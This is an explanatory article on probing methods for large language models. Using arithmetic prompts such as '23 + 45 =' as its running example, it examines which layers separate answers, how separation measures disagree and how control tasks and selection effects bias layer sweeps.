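# Which layers of a large language model separate answers most cleanly, and how arithmetic changes the picture

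## Layers, hidden states and what it means to separate answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It passes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this work) and produces a score for every piece of text that could come next. Between input and output, the model holds only long lists of numbers, one for each piece of the prompt, and every layer revises them. To find where in the stack an answer appears, researchers run many prompts through the model, collect these lists at every layer, and check how well the lists distinguish prompts that have different answers. This requires care in choosing which lists to collect and defining "different answers".

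### From "23 + 45 =" to a score for "68"

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "23 + 45 =" becomes four tokens: "23", "+", "45" and "=". Other models cut numbers differently, which changes what the next token is. Each place in this sequence is a token position, and the model keeps a separate vector for every position. An embedding table supplies each starting vector, which has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

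From there on, everything happens by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For one position, a layer does this:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + a^{(l+1)} + f^{(l+1)}$$

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses the same form, except for the numbering. The hidden state $h^{(l)}$ is the vector in the residual stream at that position after layer $l$, and $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding.

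The term $a^{(l+1)}$ is the attention output. A layer has several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted average over the current position and the ones before it. Leaving out some rescaling, and following the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, recommend, the output at position $i$ is

$$a_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j^{(l)}$$

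The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one over $j$, and determine how much each earlier position contributes. The two matrices, which differ for each head, determine which part of the vector at position $j$ the head copies to position $i$, and in what form. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, the position of "=" can receive information from "23", "+" and "45", but the position of "23" can't receive any from tokens to its right.

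The term $f^{(l+1)}$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In most current models its input is $h^{(l)} + a^{(l+1)}$, which includes the attention output from the same layer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that some designs, such as Google's PaLM, run the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so the feed-forward block's input is $h^{(l)}$ alone. The equation is a little misleading because it looks the same for both designs.

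After the last layer, $L$, two steps remain:

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(L)}\big)$$

The function norm is the final normalisation. In Llama models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The matrix $W_U$ is the unembedding, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit, or score, for "68" is the dot product of the normalised vector with the direction for "68". A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "68" is 3 higher than the logit for "69", "68" is about twenty times as probable.

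The final layer is the output of the last block, $h^{(L)}$, before the normalisation. The normalisation removes almost all information about the vector's length, so two states that differ only in length lead to practically the same prediction. A large distance between states measured before this step may therefore have almost no effect on the prediction.

Because the stream is a sum, an early layer's contribution stays in it by default. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in its part of the space until a later layer actively deletes it, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing roughly the negative of what is already there. So the groups need not move further apart with depth. One layer can add something that separates the addition problems with answer 68 from those with answer 69, and a later layer can cancel it or add so much other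 material that a given measure no longer detects the difference.

### The position of the equals sign

The four-token prompt gives four hidden states per layer. Researchers usually study the last token's state, because the model predicts the next token using only the final layer's state at that position.

At layer 0, no method could separate answers from the state at "=", because the embedding of "=" in fourth place is the same vector whichever numbers come before it. Any information about 23 and 45 that the position later holds has to arrive through attention, since the feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Each later state at "=" can therefore depend on earlier positions as well as on the state below it. Because attention can add new information at every layer, the state at layer 20 can contain things that no decoder could have found at the same position at layer 10.

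In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this transfer between positions the models need by cutting connections. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of the form A + B + C and, for the first fifteen layers, replaced each position's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place. This removes any information the position had gathered about the other numbers. They then let the last position attend to all the others in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). In the remaining layers, the only other position it could attend to was a start-of-text marker that the model cannot do without. The pruned model still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the full model gets right. On two-operand sums, which are closer to "23 + 45 =", the figure was 85 per cent, so the pruning removed something the model relies on for those sums.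 Even the 99.5 per cent result shows only that two layers of transfer are enough for the three-operand prompts; the intact model may move the numbers earlier or more than once.

Other methods also provide evidence that attention moves operand information to the last token. Nikankin and colleagues swapped the output of individual heads and feed-forward blocks for their output on another prompt, and found that very few heads matter for arithmetic. Each of these heads copies from a single position, either an operand (one of the numbers to be combined) or the operator, to the last one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) traces the arrival of operand information at the last token to specific attention blocks, in models that include Llama-3-70B and Olmo 2 7B. It leaves earlier layers out of its search for arithmetic circuits because the relevant input has not yet reached that position. *Disentangling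 Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines which token each intermediate state ranks highest. In 49 per cent of cases, this is the first operand right after attention at some layer (layer 21.4 on average), and it is never either operand after a feed-forward block. A state can carry "23" without ranking it highest, so 49 per cent is best read as a lower bound.

The choice of position strongly affects the results. When Nikankin and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates, only the last position gave high accuracy, and only from layer 16 upwards. This fits well with the two transfer layers in *All for One*, though the prompts differ and the layer numbering may too. Some papers call the first block layer 0 and others layer 1, so a one-layer difference between two papers may only reflect their numbering.

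### Groups of prompts

Researchers test whether a layer separates answers by recording its hidden state at one position for many prompts and labeling each state with the prompt's answer. They then check whether states with different labels fall into groups that a stated method, such as a distance, a trained classifier or a plot, can tell apart. Repeating this at every layer gives a layer sweep.

The label comes from the researcher, and the same states will take many others:

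| Prompt | Answer | First operand | Operation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = | 68 | 23 | addition | symbols |
| 30 + 38 = | 68 | 30 | addition | symbols |
| 23 + 46 = | 69 | 23 | addition | symbols |
| 90 − 22 = | 68 | 90 | subtraction | symbols |
| The sum of 23 and 45 is | 68 | 23 | addition | words |

A layer groups by answer if it places the first two prompts close together and the third farther away, and by first operand if it places the first and third close together and the second farther away. Both are valid structure, and a sweep across layers can peak at different depths for the two. The wording label is much easier to separate. The last prompt ends in "is" and the others end in "=", so a classifier can split symbols from words at layer 0, before the model has done any processing.

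The labels can also coincide. If the first operand is 23 in every sum in the dataset, the second operand determines the answer, so states that split cleanly by answer also split cleanly by second operand. No measurement on those prompts could show which of the two the states encode. The same problem arises less obviously when researchers keep only the prompts that the model gets right, as Nikankin and colleagues do to study successful arithmetic. On those prompts, the correct answer is also the token the model is about to produce, so a classifier for one is also a classifier for the other.

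Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn this dependence into a definition. The hypothesis in their title is the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. In the loose form in which most papers invoke it, *some* features are like that, and the survey objects that such a claim can survive any counterexample: the feature that failed was just not one of the some. Lee and colleagues propose to fix four things first: a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. Specifying the feature means giving the set of possible labels, the rule $y_f(x)$ that assigns a label to each input $x$, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores mistakes, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is then linearly represented at $l$ in $M$ over $\mathcal{D}$ if there are a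 matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen location, which must specify the token position as well as the layer. The condition holds if some linear readout predicts the label with an average loss within the tolerance over the inputs in question. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the left side is the readout's error rate, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires 95 per cent accuracy.

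In the running example, $M$ could be Llama-3-8B, $l$ the output of layer 16 at "=", $f$ the answer as one of 1,000 labels, and $\mathcal{D}$ the two-operand prompts that the model completes correctly. Changing any one of these makes a new claim that needs its own evidence. The readout also has to succeed on average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ that were not used to fit it. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and when there are fewer prompts than entries, a linear boundary can almost always split the prompts under any labelling, even a random one.

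How accurately a linear classifier can read a feature from a model's hidden states depends on how the feature is defined. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from the hidden states of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. The classifiers reached between 62 and 75 per cent accuracy when they labelled each disc as black or white. With the same model and games, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The lower accuracy with the first labels could have been mistaken for evidence that the model encodes the board non-linearly.

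The dataset can matter as much. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what", but below 30 per cent on a larger collection. They also note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure at intermediate layers, although the theory mostly concerns the last layer, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

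The definition covers only separation by a linear readout. States could lie on a circle or a spiral, with each answer in its own place, and a linear classifier might still separate them poorly.

### Can the answer be read here, and does the model use it here?

Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use, and complain that the literature often conflates them. Formation is the step from the input to the hidden state, where the question is whether the answer has become readable at a given layer. Use is the step from the hidden state to the output, where the question is whether later computation depends on what a classifier can read in that state. A trained classifier tests only formation. Testing use, as they define it, requires an intervention, which means altering the hidden state so that its label changes, running the model from there, and checking whether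 the output changes to match. With "23 + 45 =", that would mean shifting the state at "=" from the region of 68 to the region of 69 and checking whether the model now answers "69".

Interventions can also distinguish between labels that apply to the same prompts. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compares swaps that change both the operands and the result with swaps that change only the operands, such as replacing "23 + 45 =" with "30 + 38 =". The effect of the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 to 25 at the last token differs between the two kinds of swap, which links those blocks to the result and not only to the operands.

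Because the stream is additive, it is easy to mistake a layer where an answer is readable for the layer that computed it. Suppose layer 18 writes "68" into the state at "=" and no later layer deletes it. A classifier will then find "68" at layers 19 and 25, and probably at layer 30. It may well do best at layer 25, where other information in the state interferes least, even though layer 18 finished the sum.

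## How separation is measured

How well a layer separates answers depends on the measure, and two reasonable measures can rank the same layers in opposite orders. In the formulas below, $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hidden states of $n$ prompts at one layer and position, and $y_i$ is the label of prompt $i$.

### Five measures and what they reward

The most common measure is the accuracy of a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to the output of each layer while the network itself stayed fixed:

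$$\hat p(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per label, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. The score is the share of held-out prompts (those not used in training) for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. A state barely on the right side of the boundary counts as much as one far beyond it.

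The margin measures that distance. For two labels, written $y_i = \pm 1$, and a boundary $w \cdot h + b = 0$, it is

$$\gamma = \min_i \; \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest state, and it is positive only if every state lies on its own side. If the margin is large, small disturbances won't flip any label. But a single stray state can make it small or negative, and doubling the length of every state doubles it, so comparing margins across layers makes little sense until the states have a common scale.

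The scatter ratio needs no boundary. It compares how far the group averages lie from the overall average with how far the states lie from their own group's average:

$$J = \frac{\sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert h_i - \mu_c \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the $n_c$ states with label $c$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the states. Tight groups with distant centres score highly. The ratio sums over all directions, including those unrelated to the label.

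Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of states whose closest other state has the same label:

$$A_{\mathrm{NN}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{j(i)} = y_i\,\big], \qquad j(i) = \arg\min_{j \ne i} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

It rewards local grouping of any shape, including the circles and spirals that can defeat a linear probe.

For numerical answers, researchers can also fit a linear regression $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$ and report its error on held-out prompts, often as

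$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A regression can have a high $R^2$ without predicting the exact answer. Suppose the answers range evenly from 0 to 99 and the regression reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99. Its typical error is then about 2.9, and if the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the prediction gives the exact answer only about 14 per cent of the time. Being exact 95 per cent of the time would take an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Conversely, a layer that holds the last digit perfectly but nothing about the size of the number would score only about 0.01.

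### An answer in 0.8 per cent of the variance

An imaginary layer A has states with only three coordinates. The first is ±10 and the second is ±5, depending on things unrelated to the answer, such as the wording of the prompt. The third is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The coordinates vary independently, and both signs are equally common in each.

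Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the states vary most. The variances here are 100, 25 and 1.04, so the top two components hold 125/126.04 of the total, or about 99.2 per cent. Many published figures plot a layer using only its top two components. Here, such a plot would show four clusters, each with both answers mixed evenly. But a threshold at zero on the third coordinate separates the answers with an error rate of about 3 in 10 million, because it fails only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction.

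Now compare an imaginary layer B. Its unrelated coordinates are only ±1 and ±0.5, but the noise on the answer has grown to 0.5.

| Measure | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best linear boundary | 3 in 10 million | 2.3 per cent |
| Scatter ratio $J$ | 0.008 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour error, 200 prompts | close to 0 | about 3 per cent |
| $R^2$ for predicting ±1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Variance in the top two components | 99.2 per cent | 90 per cent |
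| Answer visible in a plot of those two | no | yes |

Measured by the probe, A separates the answers better than B by a huge factor, but measured by the scatter ratio, B is better by a factor of about 80. B also looks better separated in the plot, because the answer has become its direction of largest variance.

The measures disagree because they treat scale differently. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an injective affine map (any combination of stretching, rotating and shifting that doesn't merge distinct points) preserves linear separability. Dividing layer A's first two coordinates by ten is such a map. It raises the scatter ratio from 0.008 to 0.78 but doesn't change how well the best linear boundary separates the groups. A version of the ratio that first rescales every direction by its within-group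 spread is unaffected by this change. It gives 25 for A and 4 for B, in agreement with the probe. With thousands of coordinates, however, estimating those spreads takes many prompts.

The nearest-neighbour measure is also sensitive to scale, although the table doesn't show it. Layer A's unrelated coordinates have only four combinations, so among 200 prompts each state has many others that differ from it in little but the answer. If those coordinates instead followed a continuous, bell-shaped distribution with the same spreads, such close matches would be scarce, and the closest state would have the wrong answer about 12 per cent of the time. Layer B's error rate would still be only a few per cent, so the ranking would reverse.

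Most researchers fit probes with a penalty on large weights, and a coordinate with little variance needs a large weight. Rescaling the states can therefore change a penalised probe's accuracy, even though it can't change the accuracy of the best possible boundary. Standardising each coordinate before fitting removes part of this effect.

Wei and colleagues also propose a stricter measure than accuracy. It keeps every state of a target group $A$ on one side of a flat boundary, and counts how many states of the competing group $B$ have to come along:

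$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\,\min_{H \supseteq A} |B \cap H|$$

where $H$ ranges over half-spaces, the regions on one side of such a boundary. With 100 prompts per answer in layer B, a threshold on the answer coordinate that keeps all of one group would admit about seven of the other, for a score of 0.93, although the best threshold gets nearly 98 per cent right. The measure never exceeds the best achievable accuracy, and the two agree only when the groups separate perfectly. It also has a direction: swapping the groups can change the score.

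The share of variance alone can mislead about what matters to the output in real networks too. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated the hidden states of small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences. The approximations captured about 94 per cent of the variance. When the networks' decoders received them in place of the real states, the output was right 99.97 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the missing 6 per cent made no difference to the output, whereas in layer A less than 1 per cent of the variance holds the whole answer.

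### Information and ease of reading

A later layer can't contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one, because the model calculates it from the earlier one. Alain and Bengio state this with the data processing inequality. Applied to a language model, where $H^{(l)}$ stands for the hidden states at *all* positions after layer $l$ and $Y$ for the answer, it reads

$$I\big(Y; H^{(l+1)}\big) \le I\big(Y; H^{(l)}\big)$$

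The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, however complicated the decoding. No layer can have more information about the answer than the prompt does, because "23 + 45 =" already determines 68. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it.

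A linear probe measures how much of the information in a state a weighted sum can extract, and that amount can increase with depth. Suppose a state has one coordinate $p$ that is +1 if the first operand is even and −1 if it is odd, and another coordinate $q$ that does the same for the second operand. The sum is even exactly when $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the state determines whether it is even, but no linear boundary gets more than three of the four combinations right. A feed-forward block can calculate $\max(0, p+q) + \max(0, -p-q)$, which is 2 when $p$ and $q$ are equal and 0 when they aren't, and write the result to a new coordinate. The probe's accuracy then rises from 75 to 100 per cent, even though the state contains no new information.

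The non-linear function in the block is essential because an affine map alone can never improve the best linear boundary. Any boundary drawn after the map corresponds to one that was available before it. Wei and colleagues note that a non-linear activation can either separate more of the competing states from the target group or undo existing separations, and they work out conditions under which it is sure to preserve them.

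The inequality holds for all positions together but not for one alone, because attention can bring new information to "=" at every layer. So a rise in probe accuracy at "=" can mean that information arrived from other positions, that the model made information already there easier to read, or both. Probing only "=" across layers can't distinguish these explanations, though probing the operand positions as well helps a little.

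Alain and Bengio's own results come from image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent after the last block, with one tiny reversal. Training had directly pushed that network's last layer to make those same categories linearly separable. A language model is trained to predict tokens, so there is less reason to expect steady improvement from layer to layer for whatever label a researcher picks.

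Layers with random, untrained weights can also help a probe. In a small network for handwritten digits, they cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent. This is a good reason to run the same sweep on an untrained copy of the model. If a trained layer does no better than its random counterpart, its score comes from the architecture and the probe.

### Random labels and unseen operands

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed along the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to call them craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials. To estimate the skill they devised control tasks. Working with ELMo, an older language model, they trained probes to name the part of speech of each word. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the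 word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on randomly assigned ones. The difference between the two scores, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This more flexible probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real parts of speech but memorised far more of the random ones.

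The most important result for layer sweeps is that accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's two contextual layers in opposite order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it. For example, a probe that can identify the word "equipment" needs little other information to label it a noun.

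A probe on arithmetic prompts can take a similar shortcut by identifying the first operand and looking up a label for it. A matching control would assign a random answer to each first operand, so that every prompt beginning with "23 +" gets the same label, such as 41, whatever follows. If a probe does well on this control, some of its success on the real answers may also come from this shortcut, especially if some operands occur with only a few different answers.

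Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes a high value as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which extracts the property by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech task with random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's criterion, this made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that the hidden states still contain what the control task needs, because each random label depends on the word and the states contain the word. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, as the ELMo comparison suggests, so it is safer to report both accuracies at every layer than to rank layers by the difference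 alone.

Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt is a different check. There is then no rule to memorise, and accuracy on held-out prompts should fall to chance; if it doesn't, something has leaked from the training prompts into the test. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, uses ten such shuffles to set a baseline for regression probes:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

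A score of 0 means the probe does no better than with shuffled targets, and a score of 1 means it makes no errors. Scores can also be negative.

The best control targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. One control therefore gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so position alone doesn't explain their performance. Their average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured by the area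 under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Holding out operands blocks the lookup shortcut more directly. With a random split of the prompts, "23 + 45 =" may be in the test set while "23 + 44 =" and "23 + 46 =" are in the training set, so the probe can benefit from having already fitted 23. Reserving some operands, such as 23, for the test set removes that advantage. The probe can still learn the label 68 from "30 + 38 =", but it then has to apply it to "23 + 45 =". Failing this harder test is less informative than passing it, because the layer may hold the answer in a form that the probe didn't learn from its training operands.

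### The best of 32 layers

Even a fair probe gives a noisy score. If its true accuracy is 90 per cent, its score on 200 test prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200}$, or about 2.1 points. Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have the same true accuracy of 90 per cent and that their errors are independent. The highest of the 32 scores would be about two standard errors above the true value, or about 94 per cent. The extra 4 points would come entirely from choosing the highest score, and which layer had that score would be due to chance.

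Neighbouring layers share most of their content, and the same prompts tend to be hard at each of them, so real layers aren't independent. If 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high. Using more test prompts also reduces this error. With 2,000 prompts, the best score would be only about 1.4 points too high even if the layers were independent.

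The remedy is to use three separate sets of prompts, one to train the probes, one to choose the layer and one to measure accuracy at that layer. Repeating the procedure with several random seeds, each giving a different split, shows how much the chosen layer varies. If one seed selects layer 22 and the next selects layer 27, the data support a broad plateau in accuracy better than a peak at one layer. For a linear probe, the seed matters mostly because it changes the split, since fitting the probe is a convex problem. Probes with hidden layers can also reach different solutions from different starting weights.

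Two layers tested on the same prompts should be compared prompt by prompt. Suppose a late layer scores 3 points higher than the final layer on 200 prompts, and the two differ on only 12 of them, with the late layer right on 9 and the final layer right on 3. If the layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that separation peaks before the final layer, and many published curves have gaps of this size.

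### Where inside a block to read

A sweep usually reads the residual stream after each complete block. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also probed steps within the block, at eight places in every layer, including the attention output, both normalisations and the inside of the feed-forward block. Their language experiments cover nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in each text and fitted a logistic regression to these averages.

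For language models they recommend LN2 at 60 per cent depth. LN2 is the second normalisation in a block, which sits between attention and the feed-forward block. In the notation of the previous section, what the probe reads there is

$$\mathrm{norm}_2\big(h^{(l)} + a^{(l+1)}\big)$$

The measured activation is the input to a block's feed-forward network, which is the residual stream after the block's attention output is added and the sum is rescaled. In the 32-layer Llama model, 60 per cent depth means the nineteenth block.

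This choice raised average accuracy by 2.44 points over the residual stream after the final layer, and every one of the nine models gained at least 2 points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 59.9 to 62.3 per cent. Using the residual stream at the same depth gained only about half a point on average, and the smallest Llama model lost 1.1 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the place within the block. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell on 3 of the 24 tasks, including Korean sarcasm and the topics of English tweets.

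LN2, the normalised sum just after attention, was the best of the eight places tested for eight of the nine models. The same sum before normalisation was best for none, so rescaling may explain much of the gain, and the result doesn't necessarily show that the model's knowledge is clearest at that point. An average over tokens gives more weight to those with long vectors, and normalising each token first evens this out. For the remaining model, the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the best place was the output of the first matrix multiplication in the feed-forward block. That output is a linear function of LN2, so no linear probe can do better there than an ideal linear probe at LN2. The difference must come from fitting or from chance, and the fitting was rough, with 8 to 16 training examples per label and at most 100 optimisation steps.

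The selection effect applies here too. Odonnat and colleagues define the largest possible gain as the highest one on the test results across all layers and places, and they call it an upper bound that requires access to those results. LN2 at 60 per cent depth recovers 86 per cent of it. But they chose both LN2 and the 60 per cent depth using the same nine models and 24 tasks on which they then scored that choice. Using one setting for all nine models leaves less room for lucky picks than choosing one for each, so the gain is probably real, but its size on new models is uncertain. The best depth also varied, from about 50 per cent in the Llama and Gemma models to about 70 per cent in Qwen.

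In vision models, the same study favours the final layer's feed-forward activation, the stage between the two feed-forward matrix multiplications. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment on a single vision transformer, shows that the better choice can depend heavily on the data. With each measured at its best layer, the activation scored 80.2 per cent and the block output 78.0 per cent on pictures with distorted contrast, but on the ordinary versions the activation scored 85.3 per cent and the block output 92.1 per cent. That paper suggests LN2 as the safer option when the kind of data is unknown.

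The 60 per cent figure does not show where an arithmetic answer becomes readable, because none of the 24 language tasks involves computing a sum and an average over all tokens is very different from the state at "=". The method would still work well for arithmetic. If a probe can read "68" after a block but not at that block's LN2, the feed-forward block made the answer readable. A sweep that reads only complete blocks would miss this.

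## Where separation peaks outside arithmetic

In layer sweeps for labels other than sums, separation peaks anywhere from the first quarter of the network to the last few layers. Three of the studies below used almost the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and their results span nearly that whole range. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the label, the token position and the measure, and arithmetic sweeps differ in the same ways.

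### Middle layers ahead on 32 embedding tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for middle layers. It compares the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models include Pythia and Llama 3, which predict text from left to right; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which uses a recurrent update instead of attention. An embedding task turns each text into a single vector and uses only those vectors, for example to sort bank customers' messages by what they want or to score how similar two sentences are. None of the tasks depends on the model's next token, so the results don't bear directly on answers such as "68".

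On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The best layer's average lead was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and this layer was often near the middle of the network. An earlier paper, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), *Does Representation Matter?*, gives exact averages for three models:

| Model | Final layer | Best layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B (a language model adapted for embeddings) | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 points |
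| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 points |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 points |

These gains are all near the bottom of the range, so 16 points looks like an extreme.

On nearly every task, some layer does better than the final one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If they were all equally good and only noise decided their order, a layer other than the final one would do best on about 96 per cent of tasks, close to the reported 96.6 per cent. The best layer's average lead over the final layer is better evidence, though it will be somewhat inflated if the researchers chose the best layer separately for each task. Averaging over 32 tasks removes much of the noise, and the averaged curves still peak before the final layer, so the effect is probably real.

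Not all transformers peak at intermediate layers. In four image models (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose through the last layer. A fifth, AIM, which predicts image patches in order much as a language model predicts tokens, peaked at intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the early peak to training a model to predict in order. BERT fits this explanation poorly, because its intermediate layers also beat the final one even though it doesn't predict from left to right.

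### Scientific topics, clearest near the end

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found the opposite trend. They ran abstracts of scientific papers from six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics) through 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion). At every layer, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the widest possible margin, to the last token's hidden states for each of the 15 pairs of fields. Average accuracy rose towards the final layers and came close to 100 per cent.

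Computer science and electrical engineering were typically the only pair that didn't separate perfectly, and their separation broke down when the researchers masked 10 per cent of the keywords. The other pairs stayed highly separable with 50 to 60 per cent masked, so a handful of technical terms can't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that Saglam and colleagues seem to have scored each classifier on the abstracts they used to fit it. They dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because sets smaller than the number of entries in a hidden state are trivially separable. Held-out accuracy wouldn't have that problem. Larger sets can also be separable by chance. With twice as many points as coordinates, a linear boundary can still separate randomly labelled points about half the time. For Mistral Small 3, whose hidden states have 5,120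 entries, that threshold is about 5,120 abstracts per field. Within each model family, the larger models separated the topics better, but wider vectors would help on fitted data whatever they encoded.

Every layer of a model has the same width, so width can't explain why separation rises with depth. But some layers spread their states over more directions than others, which also makes arbitrary labels easier to fit. Repeating the sweep with shuffled topic labels would show how much of the rise comes from this spread.

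The curves for the Gemma and Mistral models also have a sawtooth shape, with separability rising and falling from one layer to the next. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, and the whole-text layers separated topics better. For Mistral, Saglam and colleagues attribute the pattern to several attention heads sharing some of their weights. This explanation is less convincing, because every layer of both Mistral and Llama 3.1 shares weights this way. In models like these, which of two neighbouring layers separates topics better may have little to do with depth.

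### Distances, boundaries and the last token

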